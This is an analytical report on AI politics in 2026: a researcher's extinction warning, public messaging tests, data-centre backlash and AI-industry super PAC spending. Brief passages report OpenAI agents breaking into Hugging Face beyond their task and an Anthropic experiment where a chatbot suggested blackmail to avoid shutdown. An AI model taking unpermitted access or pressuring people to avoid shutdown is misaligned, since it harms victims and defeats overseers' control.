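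The break-in fits Omohundro's argument on a small scale, because a system with a limited task took something without permission to help complete it. It doesn't show that such systems would take over the world. But a politician could describe it without explaining the paperclip thought experiment, and it had a named victim. On 4 August Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" and called for mandatory rules, giving the hacking incidents as his reason (Gottheimer 2026, *STATEMENT*). He and the state legislators were therefore alarmed before Coxon posted anything.

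### Coxon's week

On Sunday 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in a blog post that AI was improving faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control it. On Tuesday evening, California time, Coxon posted his resignation. The post was not entirely spontaneous, since he had already given the story to the Wall Street Journal, as Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* points out.

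Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said he had heard executives and senior researchers express fear in private and then choose milder words for the press. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made more likely. He wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

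Anthropic's Evan Hubinger then posted that Coxon was correct. In the same post, he estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Joe Benton called Coxon's account broadly accurate.

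Hubinger soon clarified that present models posed little danger of this kind, but the clarification spread less widely than the original claim. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman also misreported his estimate as under 10% in *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN report that local stations republished.

By Wednesday the story was on television. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) ran for seven minutes that evening, and CBS News and Bret Baier of Fox both interviewed Coxon. The singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Coxon had a Wikipedia article within a day.

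Reporters then looked into his background. He had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI and only four months at Anthropic. He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from making the company's technology sound powerful before it went public. He still owned equity in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it do so later.

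That admission supports the complaint that he wasn't really a whistleblower. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted documents, dates and examples, and thought that without them he would cause more anxiety than change. She also wrote that he proposed nothing for the public or regulators to act on. This is a little unfair, since he did mention a temporary ban, though without saying how anyone would enforce it. He revealed at most what his colleagues believed, and several of them had signed a statement about it six weeks earlier.

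Politicians responded within two days. Rozen reported for Reuters that the reaction was broader than it had been to earlier warnings from company staff. Democrats led it, including Senators Mark Kelly and Chris Murphy, both possible presidential candidates, and a smaller number of Republicans joined them. Ted Cruz said on the daytime talk show *The View* that he had "read that whole tweet thread", according to AInauten's *Lawmakers blast AI companies after researcher warns of human extinction by 2030*. Senators are rarely so specific about what they have read, so his remark is better evidence of Coxon's influence than the timing alone. However, Cruz was already working on a bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, who had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it for quite a while.

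According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's sale of shares should wait until someone had investigated the whistleblower's claims. Sacks had argued against AI regulation for two years, but he could use an extinction warning against a company he disliked without believing it. On 12 September Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and called on the industry to slow down.

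### Why this warning and not the others?

Coxon's post passed 150 million views in under two days. A post by Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, got about 1 million in the same time, and Jan Leike's May 2024 post got 6.1 million in total, according to Lichtenberg.

The Associated Press reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but it was treating views as people, and a reach that large is very unlikely. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) includes data showing that X had about 125 million daily users on mobile devices in January, so roughly 80% of them would have had to see the posts in one night. X must have counted many people several times. Still, if X counted views the same way for all three posts, the gap between their totals is far too large to come from repeat views.

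Coxon told Wired that the response to his post was "a question of timing", meaning that models had recently escaped from their tests. The first official letters fit this explanation, since Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal both wrote to OpenAI that week about its agents' behaviour rather than the chance of extinction. But "Pacing the Frontier" came out much closer to the Hugging Face disclosure, with more than 1,100 signatories, including several chief scientists, and drew no comparable response. Pachocki's warning, two days before Coxon's, didn't either. The incidents had prepared the audience, but they don't explain why it responded to Coxon's post in particular.

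Lichtenberg puts more weight on the backlash against data centres, which had given politicians good reason to criticise AI companies publicly. The backlash probably made senators more likely to reply, but it doesn't explain what they said very well, because none of the replies Rozen lists mentions electricity bills or data centres. Sharma also resigned just as opinion was turning, and he got little benefit from it.

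Being an insider can't have been enough either, since Leike and Sharma were insiders too, and Leike had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, while Coxon was fairly junior. The difference was that other insiders answered him. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies more shocking than the resignation, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the warning as "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger had backed it. A departing employee may have a grudge, but a manager who still works at the company and publicly agrees with him is much harder to dismiss. Hourly view counts could show how much Hubinger added, but nobody seems to have published them.

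Coxon also wrote more plainly than Leike or Sharma. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical", but in the line he quotes, Leike complains about how OpenAI was managed, saying it had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", and explained this in a footnote on the "meta-crisis", which Gizmodo joked about. Coxon said that AI might kill everyone and gave a date. A reader could understand that, and be frightened by it, without knowing anything about the industry.

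X helped, but probably no more than it had helped the others. AI researchers, their employers and the reporters who cover them all use it, so a dispute among insiders quickly reaches people who can spread it further. *Rabble-rousers in the new king's court*, a study of Twitter before it became X, found that the platform's algorithm concentrated attention on fewer accounts than a chronological feed would, and favoured accounts that posted agitating material. The phrase "kill us all" is clearly agitating. But Leike and Sharma posted on the same platform, so unless its algorithm changed greatly after February, the platform can only have magnified differences that had another cause.

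The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety groups were already signing up online content creators to warn about the technology. Nobody has shown that those creators spread Coxon's post.

In February, the same week that Sharma resigned, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published a post about how AI would transform jobs, comparing the state of AI to the eve of the pandemic. It drew 56 million views in 36 hours. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) noted that the subject "hardly registers in the White House and Congress". Before the hacks, Washington could ignore a post about AI that reached tens of millions of people, but by September politicians had incidents they could ask questions about.

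Most likely, the hacks made the warning believable, its plain wording and Hubinger's reply made it spread, and resentment of the industry gave politicians a reason to address it. Chance may also have mattered a great deal. We can't tell from one episode how often a post like Coxon's would have gone unnoticed if a few well-followed accounts had missed it.

### How a crowd can be wrong

The standard model of an information cascade shows how much can depend on the first few people. In the model, a claim is as likely to be true as false, and people decide one after another whether to accept it. Each person has a private clue with a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer, and can see earlier people's choices but not their clues. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

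The first person follows the clue and is right with probability 0.6. If the second person's clue agrees with the first person's choice, the second makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and a coin decides. There are three possible results for the pair:

- Both are right. After a right first choice, the second person is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the chance is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.
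- Both are wrong. After a wrong first choice, the second person is wrong with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the chance is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.
- They disagree, which takes up the remaining 0.24.

If the first two people agree, the third should copy them even if the third clue contradicts them. The second person's choice is weaker evidence than the first's, because the second may have flipped a coin, but together the two choices outweigh one contrary clue. The fourth person knows the third was copying and learns nothing from that choice, so the fourth copies too, as does everyone after that. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

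Let W be the probability that the crowd ends up wrong. Then

W = 0.28 + 0.24 × W, so W = 0.28 / 0.76 ≈ 0.37.

The crowd is right about 63% of the time, hardly better than one person alone, because the later people copy and almost everything they know goes unused. If 101 of them instead wrote down their clues in secret and took a majority vote, they would be right about 98% of the time.

This is why a claim's reach is weak evidence that it is true. In the model, agreement among a million people multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.48/0.28, or about 1.7, the same as agreement between the first two people. Someone who had put the chance of extinction at 5% would raise it to about 8% on learning that such a crowd believed the extinction claim, and would have no reason to raise it further as the crowd grew. View counts on X are even weaker evidence, because people can see a post without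 believing it.

The cascade model fits Coxon's colleagues much less well than it fits his audience. People in a cascade copy others because their own information is poor. Anyone whose own clue is right more than about 63% of the time should follow that clue and ignore the crowd. Hubinger and Marks study AI models professionally and didn't need a stranger's post to form their views. They could also explain their reasons, whereas people in the cascade model see only one another's choices.

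Their direct knowledge is limited, though. They can testify that senior staff are frightened, that models have broken out of tests, and that Anthropic has no finished plan for aligning superintelligence. On those points, a few well-placed witnesses are worth more than any number of opinions. But their percentages for extinction are forecasts, made by people who have the same employer and read the same arguments, many of whom joined Anthropic because they were already worried. The 533 Anthropic signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" therefore represent far fewer than 533 independent opinions, and those employees signed a request for tools, not an estimate of the risk.

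Asking experts separately avoids some of the copying. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. When the question mentioned losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10%. The estimate is not very precise, since it doubled with the wording of the question. But the survey covered a much wider group than Anthropic's staff, and it shows that many researchers took the danger seriously four years before Coxon posted.

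## What persuades the public and what moves voters

Jacob Coxon's resignation posts reached a mass audience in September 2026, but they didn't make AI a leading election issue in the United States. A month later, in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy, and AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues. Yet 61% of the same voters disliked politicians who supported building data centres near them, while 8% liked such politicians. Some campaigners who feared extinction had already concluded that it was the wrong concern to lead with, and had run experiments to find a better one.

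### Testing the message

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This technique, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), forces people to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important.

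Jobs was the highest-scoring theme, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and rose only to fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The ranking is relative, so it doesn't show how many people any message would persuade. Jobs could rank first and extinction last whether the messages persuaded many people or few. Focus groups gave some reason to doubt the jobs message in particular. People cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw a political remedy, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

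The test also used only three messages per theme, a small sample of the ways to talk about each one. Mental health did badly largely because of one line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that line, people picked the theme as best about as often as they picked it as worst. A better-written warning about extinction might have done better too. The test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

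Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who campaign on AI safety. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so their finding that extinction messages do badly is more believable than it would be from an opponent. But they also have a strategy to promote. They want to organise people around concerns about jobs and children, then use that pressure to win testing, audits and liability laws that would also guard against catastrophe. They admit that politicians might stop at something smaller, such as age limits for chatbots.

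The British group Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, set out plans for similar experiments in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a request for $52,750. Its March 2026 trial of 3,467 British adults included a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter of them signed. Extinction again did worst, scoring 14 on an index of willingness to act, with environmental harm set at 100. Job losses scored only 58, so the American result for jobs may not hold elsewhere, or when people are asked to do something.

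Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that warnings of extinction do badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond best to dangers they can connect with their own lives. They haven't tested these explanations on AI. They show that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 open letters and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots.

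The argument itself may be part of the trouble. Koçak and colleagues, whose study of podcast guests first appeared in December 2025, traced each dispute to its starting premises. On existential risk, 40% of these premises were claims about causes, 26% were forecasts, and only 11% were values. In the dispute over AI companions, about a third were values. Across all topics, pessimistic arguments also needed slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.9 against 5.5.

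The guests were mostly experts, so these figures describe the arguments and not how the public hears them. But they may help explain why a parent can object to a chatbot befriending a child without hearing any argument, while someone new to the extinction claim must first accept predictions about machines that nobody has built.

### The distraction charge

Many AI ethics researchers object instead that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to this view, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

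Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the charge into four claims about what such talk does:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It helps companies turn public debate towards the future.
4. It leads politicians to propose laws about future systems.

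Even if all four are true, present harms suffer only if attention is limited, so that more for one danger leaves less for another.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all Americans except 1,500 Britons in the second. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely it was and how much it would matter.

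The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests.

| Rating | First study (3,000 people) | Second study (3,000) | Third study (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
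| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which was just short of statistical significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third study. Every group in that third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

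This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, since participants gave their ratings straight after reading. Participants could also rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but a senator's office that spends a month on one bill can't spend that month on another.

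The charge against legislators therefore needs evidence about legislators. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in the same period in which he vetoed SB 1047, and that President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. These examples show that politicians can deal with both kinds of harm, but not what the same politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute and so has a side in this dispute, but he and his co-authors concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning biased training data may do nothing about a future system that escapes control.

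According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, concludes that the experiments are evidence against the idea that such fears simply distract individuals, but do not show how they affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

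The evidence on institutions is mixed. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its work in 2025, as the critics had feared, but ministers moved it towards crime and national security, which are also present dangers. Researchers could settle the question by comparing grants, committee hearings and staff hours before and after 2023. Until they do, the experiments answer the critics' charge for newspaper readers but leave most of it unanswered for governments.

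### Paying for an audience

For about a decade, donors worried about AI spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how some of the groups they backed, and several newer ones, then turned to the general public. Even Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI, who had long treated public persuasion as a distraction, took it up. He and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares toured to promote it. In February 2026 the two men met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat, had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April.

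Groups without a large audience could pay creators who had one. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. A single video that it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California, supported about a dozen creators on condition that 60% of their output during the programme dealt with AI's effects on society.

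These figures measure only exposure, and nobody has published a test of whether the videos changed minds. SciShow's Hank Green, who made one of the sponsored episodes, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. Many of the videos never mention extinction and deal instead with work or odd behaviour by existing models.

Creators also learn quickly what attracts viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he found a grimmer detail in Anthropic's paper and changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". It then reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but a creator who chooses titles this way will give viewers a more frightening picture than the research does.

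In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about extinction and posted 34 messages on the online forum of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed inflammatory talk by "doomers". One alleged attacker is poor evidence of how a message affects millions of people, but a campaign that tells strangers a company may kill them all has to expect that a few will think violence is justified.

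### Support for rules, fear of extinction and votes

Polls on AI measure at least three different opinions, and campaigners on both sides tend to quote whichever suits them.

Support for regulation is broad but not very intense. *UK Compass*, based on a survey of 2,774 British adults, found that the public overwhelmingly favours more active regulation. But in an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, only about four in ten American voters said new AI laws should be a high priority for the next Congress, while about eight in ten said the same of the cost of living (National Herald, *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*). A politician can therefore vote against AI rules that most people want and expect few of them to mind much.

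The share of people who express fear of extinction from AI depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI when the survey raised the subject. When the research group Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without mentioning AI, 9% named it, far fewer than named climate change (58%) or nuclear weapons (42%).

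People who believe AI is dangerous don't necessarily worry about it either. In an older American survey that Wilson discusses on the EA Forum, 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, yet 72% worried about AI little or not at all. All these polls predate the break-ins and warnings of 2026, which may have raised the numbers.

By the November 2026 midterms, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A voter could think this because of lost jobs or fake videos, without expecting AI to cause human extinction.

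Data centres mattered more at the polls. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in the same exit poll, 23% of voters called them "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes that 56% as referring to "AI and data centers", so it is risky to treat the figure as a measure of concern about either one alone. Voters could also call several issues crucial. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found much the same level of concern in its own exit poll, but reported that the economy and disapproval of President Trump did the most to decide the election.

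Voters approved 40 of the 41 local measures to restrict data centres. This count slightly overstates the movement's success, because 21 of the measures were in Ohio and some only tightened zoning or required approval for new sites, as the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out. Cato, a libertarian think tank, dislikes such restrictions, but its caution about the count is fair.

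It is harder to say whether data centres changed which party people voted for. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by researchers who surveyed 1,000 adults in August, reports that opponents of data centres favoured Democratic candidates for the House by 48% to 25%. The link held after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. But they measured views on data centres and candidates in a single survey, so some people may have turned against data centres because Democrats they already liked were attacking them. CBS found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby and still voted Republican.

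### Allies who did not share the fear

In August 2026, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* described scattered local protests growing into a national movement that crossed party lines. The risk-focused camp had never had a comparable movement. A March protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office calling for a halt to the AI race had drawn between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

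The survey in Talking Points Memo asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed data centres. Environmental damage came up most often, in 28% of answers. Another 15% mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life, 10% mentioned utility bills, and 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers. Few people, then, opposed data centres because they feared AI would cause human extinction.

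The two causes still had a common opponent in the AI industry, and data centres are one of the few parts of that industry that voters can see. Weigel (2025) reports in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that candidates who campaigned on electricity costs in 2025 had already found a wider, underlying hostility to AI. The committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns, an ally of the industry, complained in a letter quoted in PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* that it could not fix the "toxic brand" of an entire industry.

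Campaigners for AI safety adapted their message. When Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress, a group supporting him broadcast advertisements that blamed AI for "giant data centers, draining our water supply, relentless noise", as quoted in Colorado Politics' *AI is already reshaping US politics at every level* (2026). The RAISE Act does not cover water or noise. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), a Hebrew-language report drawing on Politico, credits the camp's success at the polls to recasting an abstract fear as concerns about jobs, children's safety and data centres. It counts 659 Democratic advertisements that mentioned data centres in the 2026 campaign, up from none between 2020 and 2024, though Democrats had many reasons of their own to run them.

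The alliance divided the risk-focused camp. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains extinction risk to ordinary people, said in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First argued that Congress would legislate on AI anyway and that organised groups of voters would decide what went into the law, so the concerns of people worried about extinction would be left out if they brought no voters with them.

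Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, feared instead that a movement that took up everybody's complaints, an "omnicause", might win a law that dealt with all of them except extinction. He thought the camp's main assets were its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular campaign could damage both. For example, the Center for AI Safety had parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would want the labs shut.

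McCoy is probably right about how to get people to listen, since the message tests and the polls both suggest that warnings about extinction alone won't draw many people to a town hall. But Leicht's worry is more serious once legislators start to bargain, because companies can satisfy most opponents of data centres without making AI any safer. They can pay for their own electricity, use less water or build somewhere else. Analysts quoted by the Free Press Journal expected some projects to move to other states, and Cato notes that Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. A resident of Ohio would see such a move as a victory, but it wouldn't help someone who fears that a model will escape human control, and American inspectors may find it harder to visit computers abroad.

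Politicians who took up both causes tended to merge them. Greg Casar, who had joined Sanders that September in proposing a ban on superintelligence, said after the election that the new Democratic majority must protect "Americans' jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). "Lives" could refer to extinction, but Casar attributes the danger to the people who own AI.

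## How both sides turned to lobbying and election spending

While residents fought data centres at town halls and in local ballots, investors, executives and researchers from the AI industry paid for advertisements in races for Congress. Their money went through two rival networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give money to candidates or plan advertisements with them. One network continued the accelerationists' fight against state AI laws. The other drew much of its early support from Anthropic and from people close to effective altruism.

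### Who pays for the two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, the month after the Senate removed the ten-year freeze on state AI laws from President Trump's tax bill. Fortune (2025) noted at the launch that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the freeze. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them.

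The main committee funds Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Another arm, Building the Future, started advertising for supporters of data centres in mid-October 2026. Build American AI, a non-profit, advertises about legislation rather than candidates and doesn't have to name its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

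The network copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, by advertising on whatever issues voters already cared about (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026). When American Mission backed Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, it called him a "Trump conservative" and praised technology investment without mentioning AI (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025).

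Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Public First has a similar structure, with Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans and a non-profit parent, Public First Action. In February 2026 Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU (2026)). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* attributed half of the $80 million raised by late September to Anthropic, which implies a second gift of about $20 million.

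Anthropic's staff also gave their own money. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $1 million from Dario Amodei, almost as much from the researcher Peter Lofgren, and $400,000 from Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI.

Neither network is open about all its money. Anthropic donated to Public First Action on the condition that nobody use the money to influence federal elections. Filings collected in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) show that the non-profit had sent these two super PACs about $23 million by the end of September. If the non-profit kept to Anthropic's condition, that $23 million came from other donors, whom the public can't identify. The condition restricts Anthropic's influence less than it seems to, because paying for a group's other work frees other donors' money for elections.

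Although Transformer is sympathetic to AI safety, its *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* had raised this problem when at least $5.5 million was untraceable. The Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, filed a complaint alleging that American Mission and Think Big, on the other side, were illegally hiding who received their payments.

Leading the Future takes its arguments for a single national rulebook and for beating China from Andreessen's version of accelerationism, but none of the anonymous Twitter users who founded e/acc is among the group's top donors. A single rulebook also suits Andreessen's firm, which owns stakes in OpenAI and many AI start-ups that would rather follow one light set of rules than fifty. Public First's named donors come largely from AI safety circles around San Francisco. Its policy suits Anthropic, which already writes the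 safety frameworks that the new state laws require and would like its competitors to bear the same costs.

OpenAI is hard to place on either side. The company says it is independent of Leading the Future, but its head of global policy reportedly helped conceive the group (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026). Many of its employees took the other side. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that their donations lined up with those of OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic.

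By the end of March, OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000 directly to campaigns and Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. These sums are small compared with what the super PACs have, but a campaign can choose to spend direct donations on staff or rallies, while a super PAC has to guess what would help.

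### Why the win rates can't be compared

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, or 59%. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, or 85%, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published the figures. These figures don't show that Leading the Future spent its money better.

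Many of Leading the Future's candidates would have won anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports, based on the two networks' filings, that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political money, calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which lets a group reward future lawmakers cheaply and improve its win record. A committee that picked 48 candidates who each had an 85% chance of winning would expect about 41 victories even if its advertisements had no effect. To measure the effect, someone would have to compare the results with forecasts made before the advertisements ran.

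The percentages also don't reflect how much each group spent on each race. Leading the Future's largest effort was against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, but his defeat isn't among the 41 wins because the network was opposing him. Public First's party committees put 57% of their advertising money into the same race, yet it counts as only one loss out of 17.

Party also affected the results. By Citation Needed's count, half of Leading the Future's spending supported Republicans, in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere. The network spent about $5 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans in the closest races lost, whichever AI network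 had backed them. Public First also backed Republicans who lost, including Rhett Marques in Alabama, on whom it had spent $960,000.

Newspapers have published different totals for AI spending because they count different things. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives the largest total.

| What the count covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's advertising for or against federal candidates | $37.3m in 50 races | Citation Needed |
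| Leading the Future's total spending | At least $54m | NDTV Profit |
| Federal advertising by Public First's two party committees | $26.4m | Transformer |
| Public First's total spending, by its own count | Over $63m | NDTV Profit |
| Both networks, primaries only | $50.7m | Sledge |
| All AI super PACs | $79m in 68 seats | Stan |
| AI and cryptocurrency super PACs | $250m | White |

Fairshake, which spent $166 million, accounts for most of the gap between the last two rows. The $79 million also covers committees outside the two networks, including smaller groups such as the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter rules.

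The networks' own totals are larger than their reported advertising because the totals can include state races, transfers to other committees, salaries and advertisements about issues. Leading the Future, for example, spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, which a count of spending on congressional races leaves out. Outsiders can check most of the reported advertising candidate by candidate, but they have to rely on Public First's own account for much of its $63 million.

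Another problem with using White's headline figure as evidence about AI is that it mostly reflects one crypto group's spending on one race. White found that crypto and AI groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side in the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. More than $64 million of the losing side's total came from the crypto group Fairshake, which tried and failed to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio.

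### Alex Bores in New York

Bores entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in October 2025. Leading the Future made him its first target the next month, when he was far from leading a crowded field. Weigel thought the attack helped Bores by letting him present himself as the candidate the AI industry feared.

The network claimed in its first television advertisement against Bores that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency entrepreneur, were backing him. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* calls this inaccurate and explains that Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, a movement Bankman-Fried had also funded. The claim was misleading about the new race, but Bankman-Fried's super PAC had spent $100,000 supporting Bores's first campaign for the state assembly in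 2022, the Los Angeles Times found.

By March Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million attacking Bores. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported that a poll by Public First Action still put him on 20%, a point ahead of another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. Public First Action wanted Bores to look like a winner, so the poll is weak evidence that he was ahead. But the day before the primary, WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that the advertisements seemed mainly to have made Bores better known.

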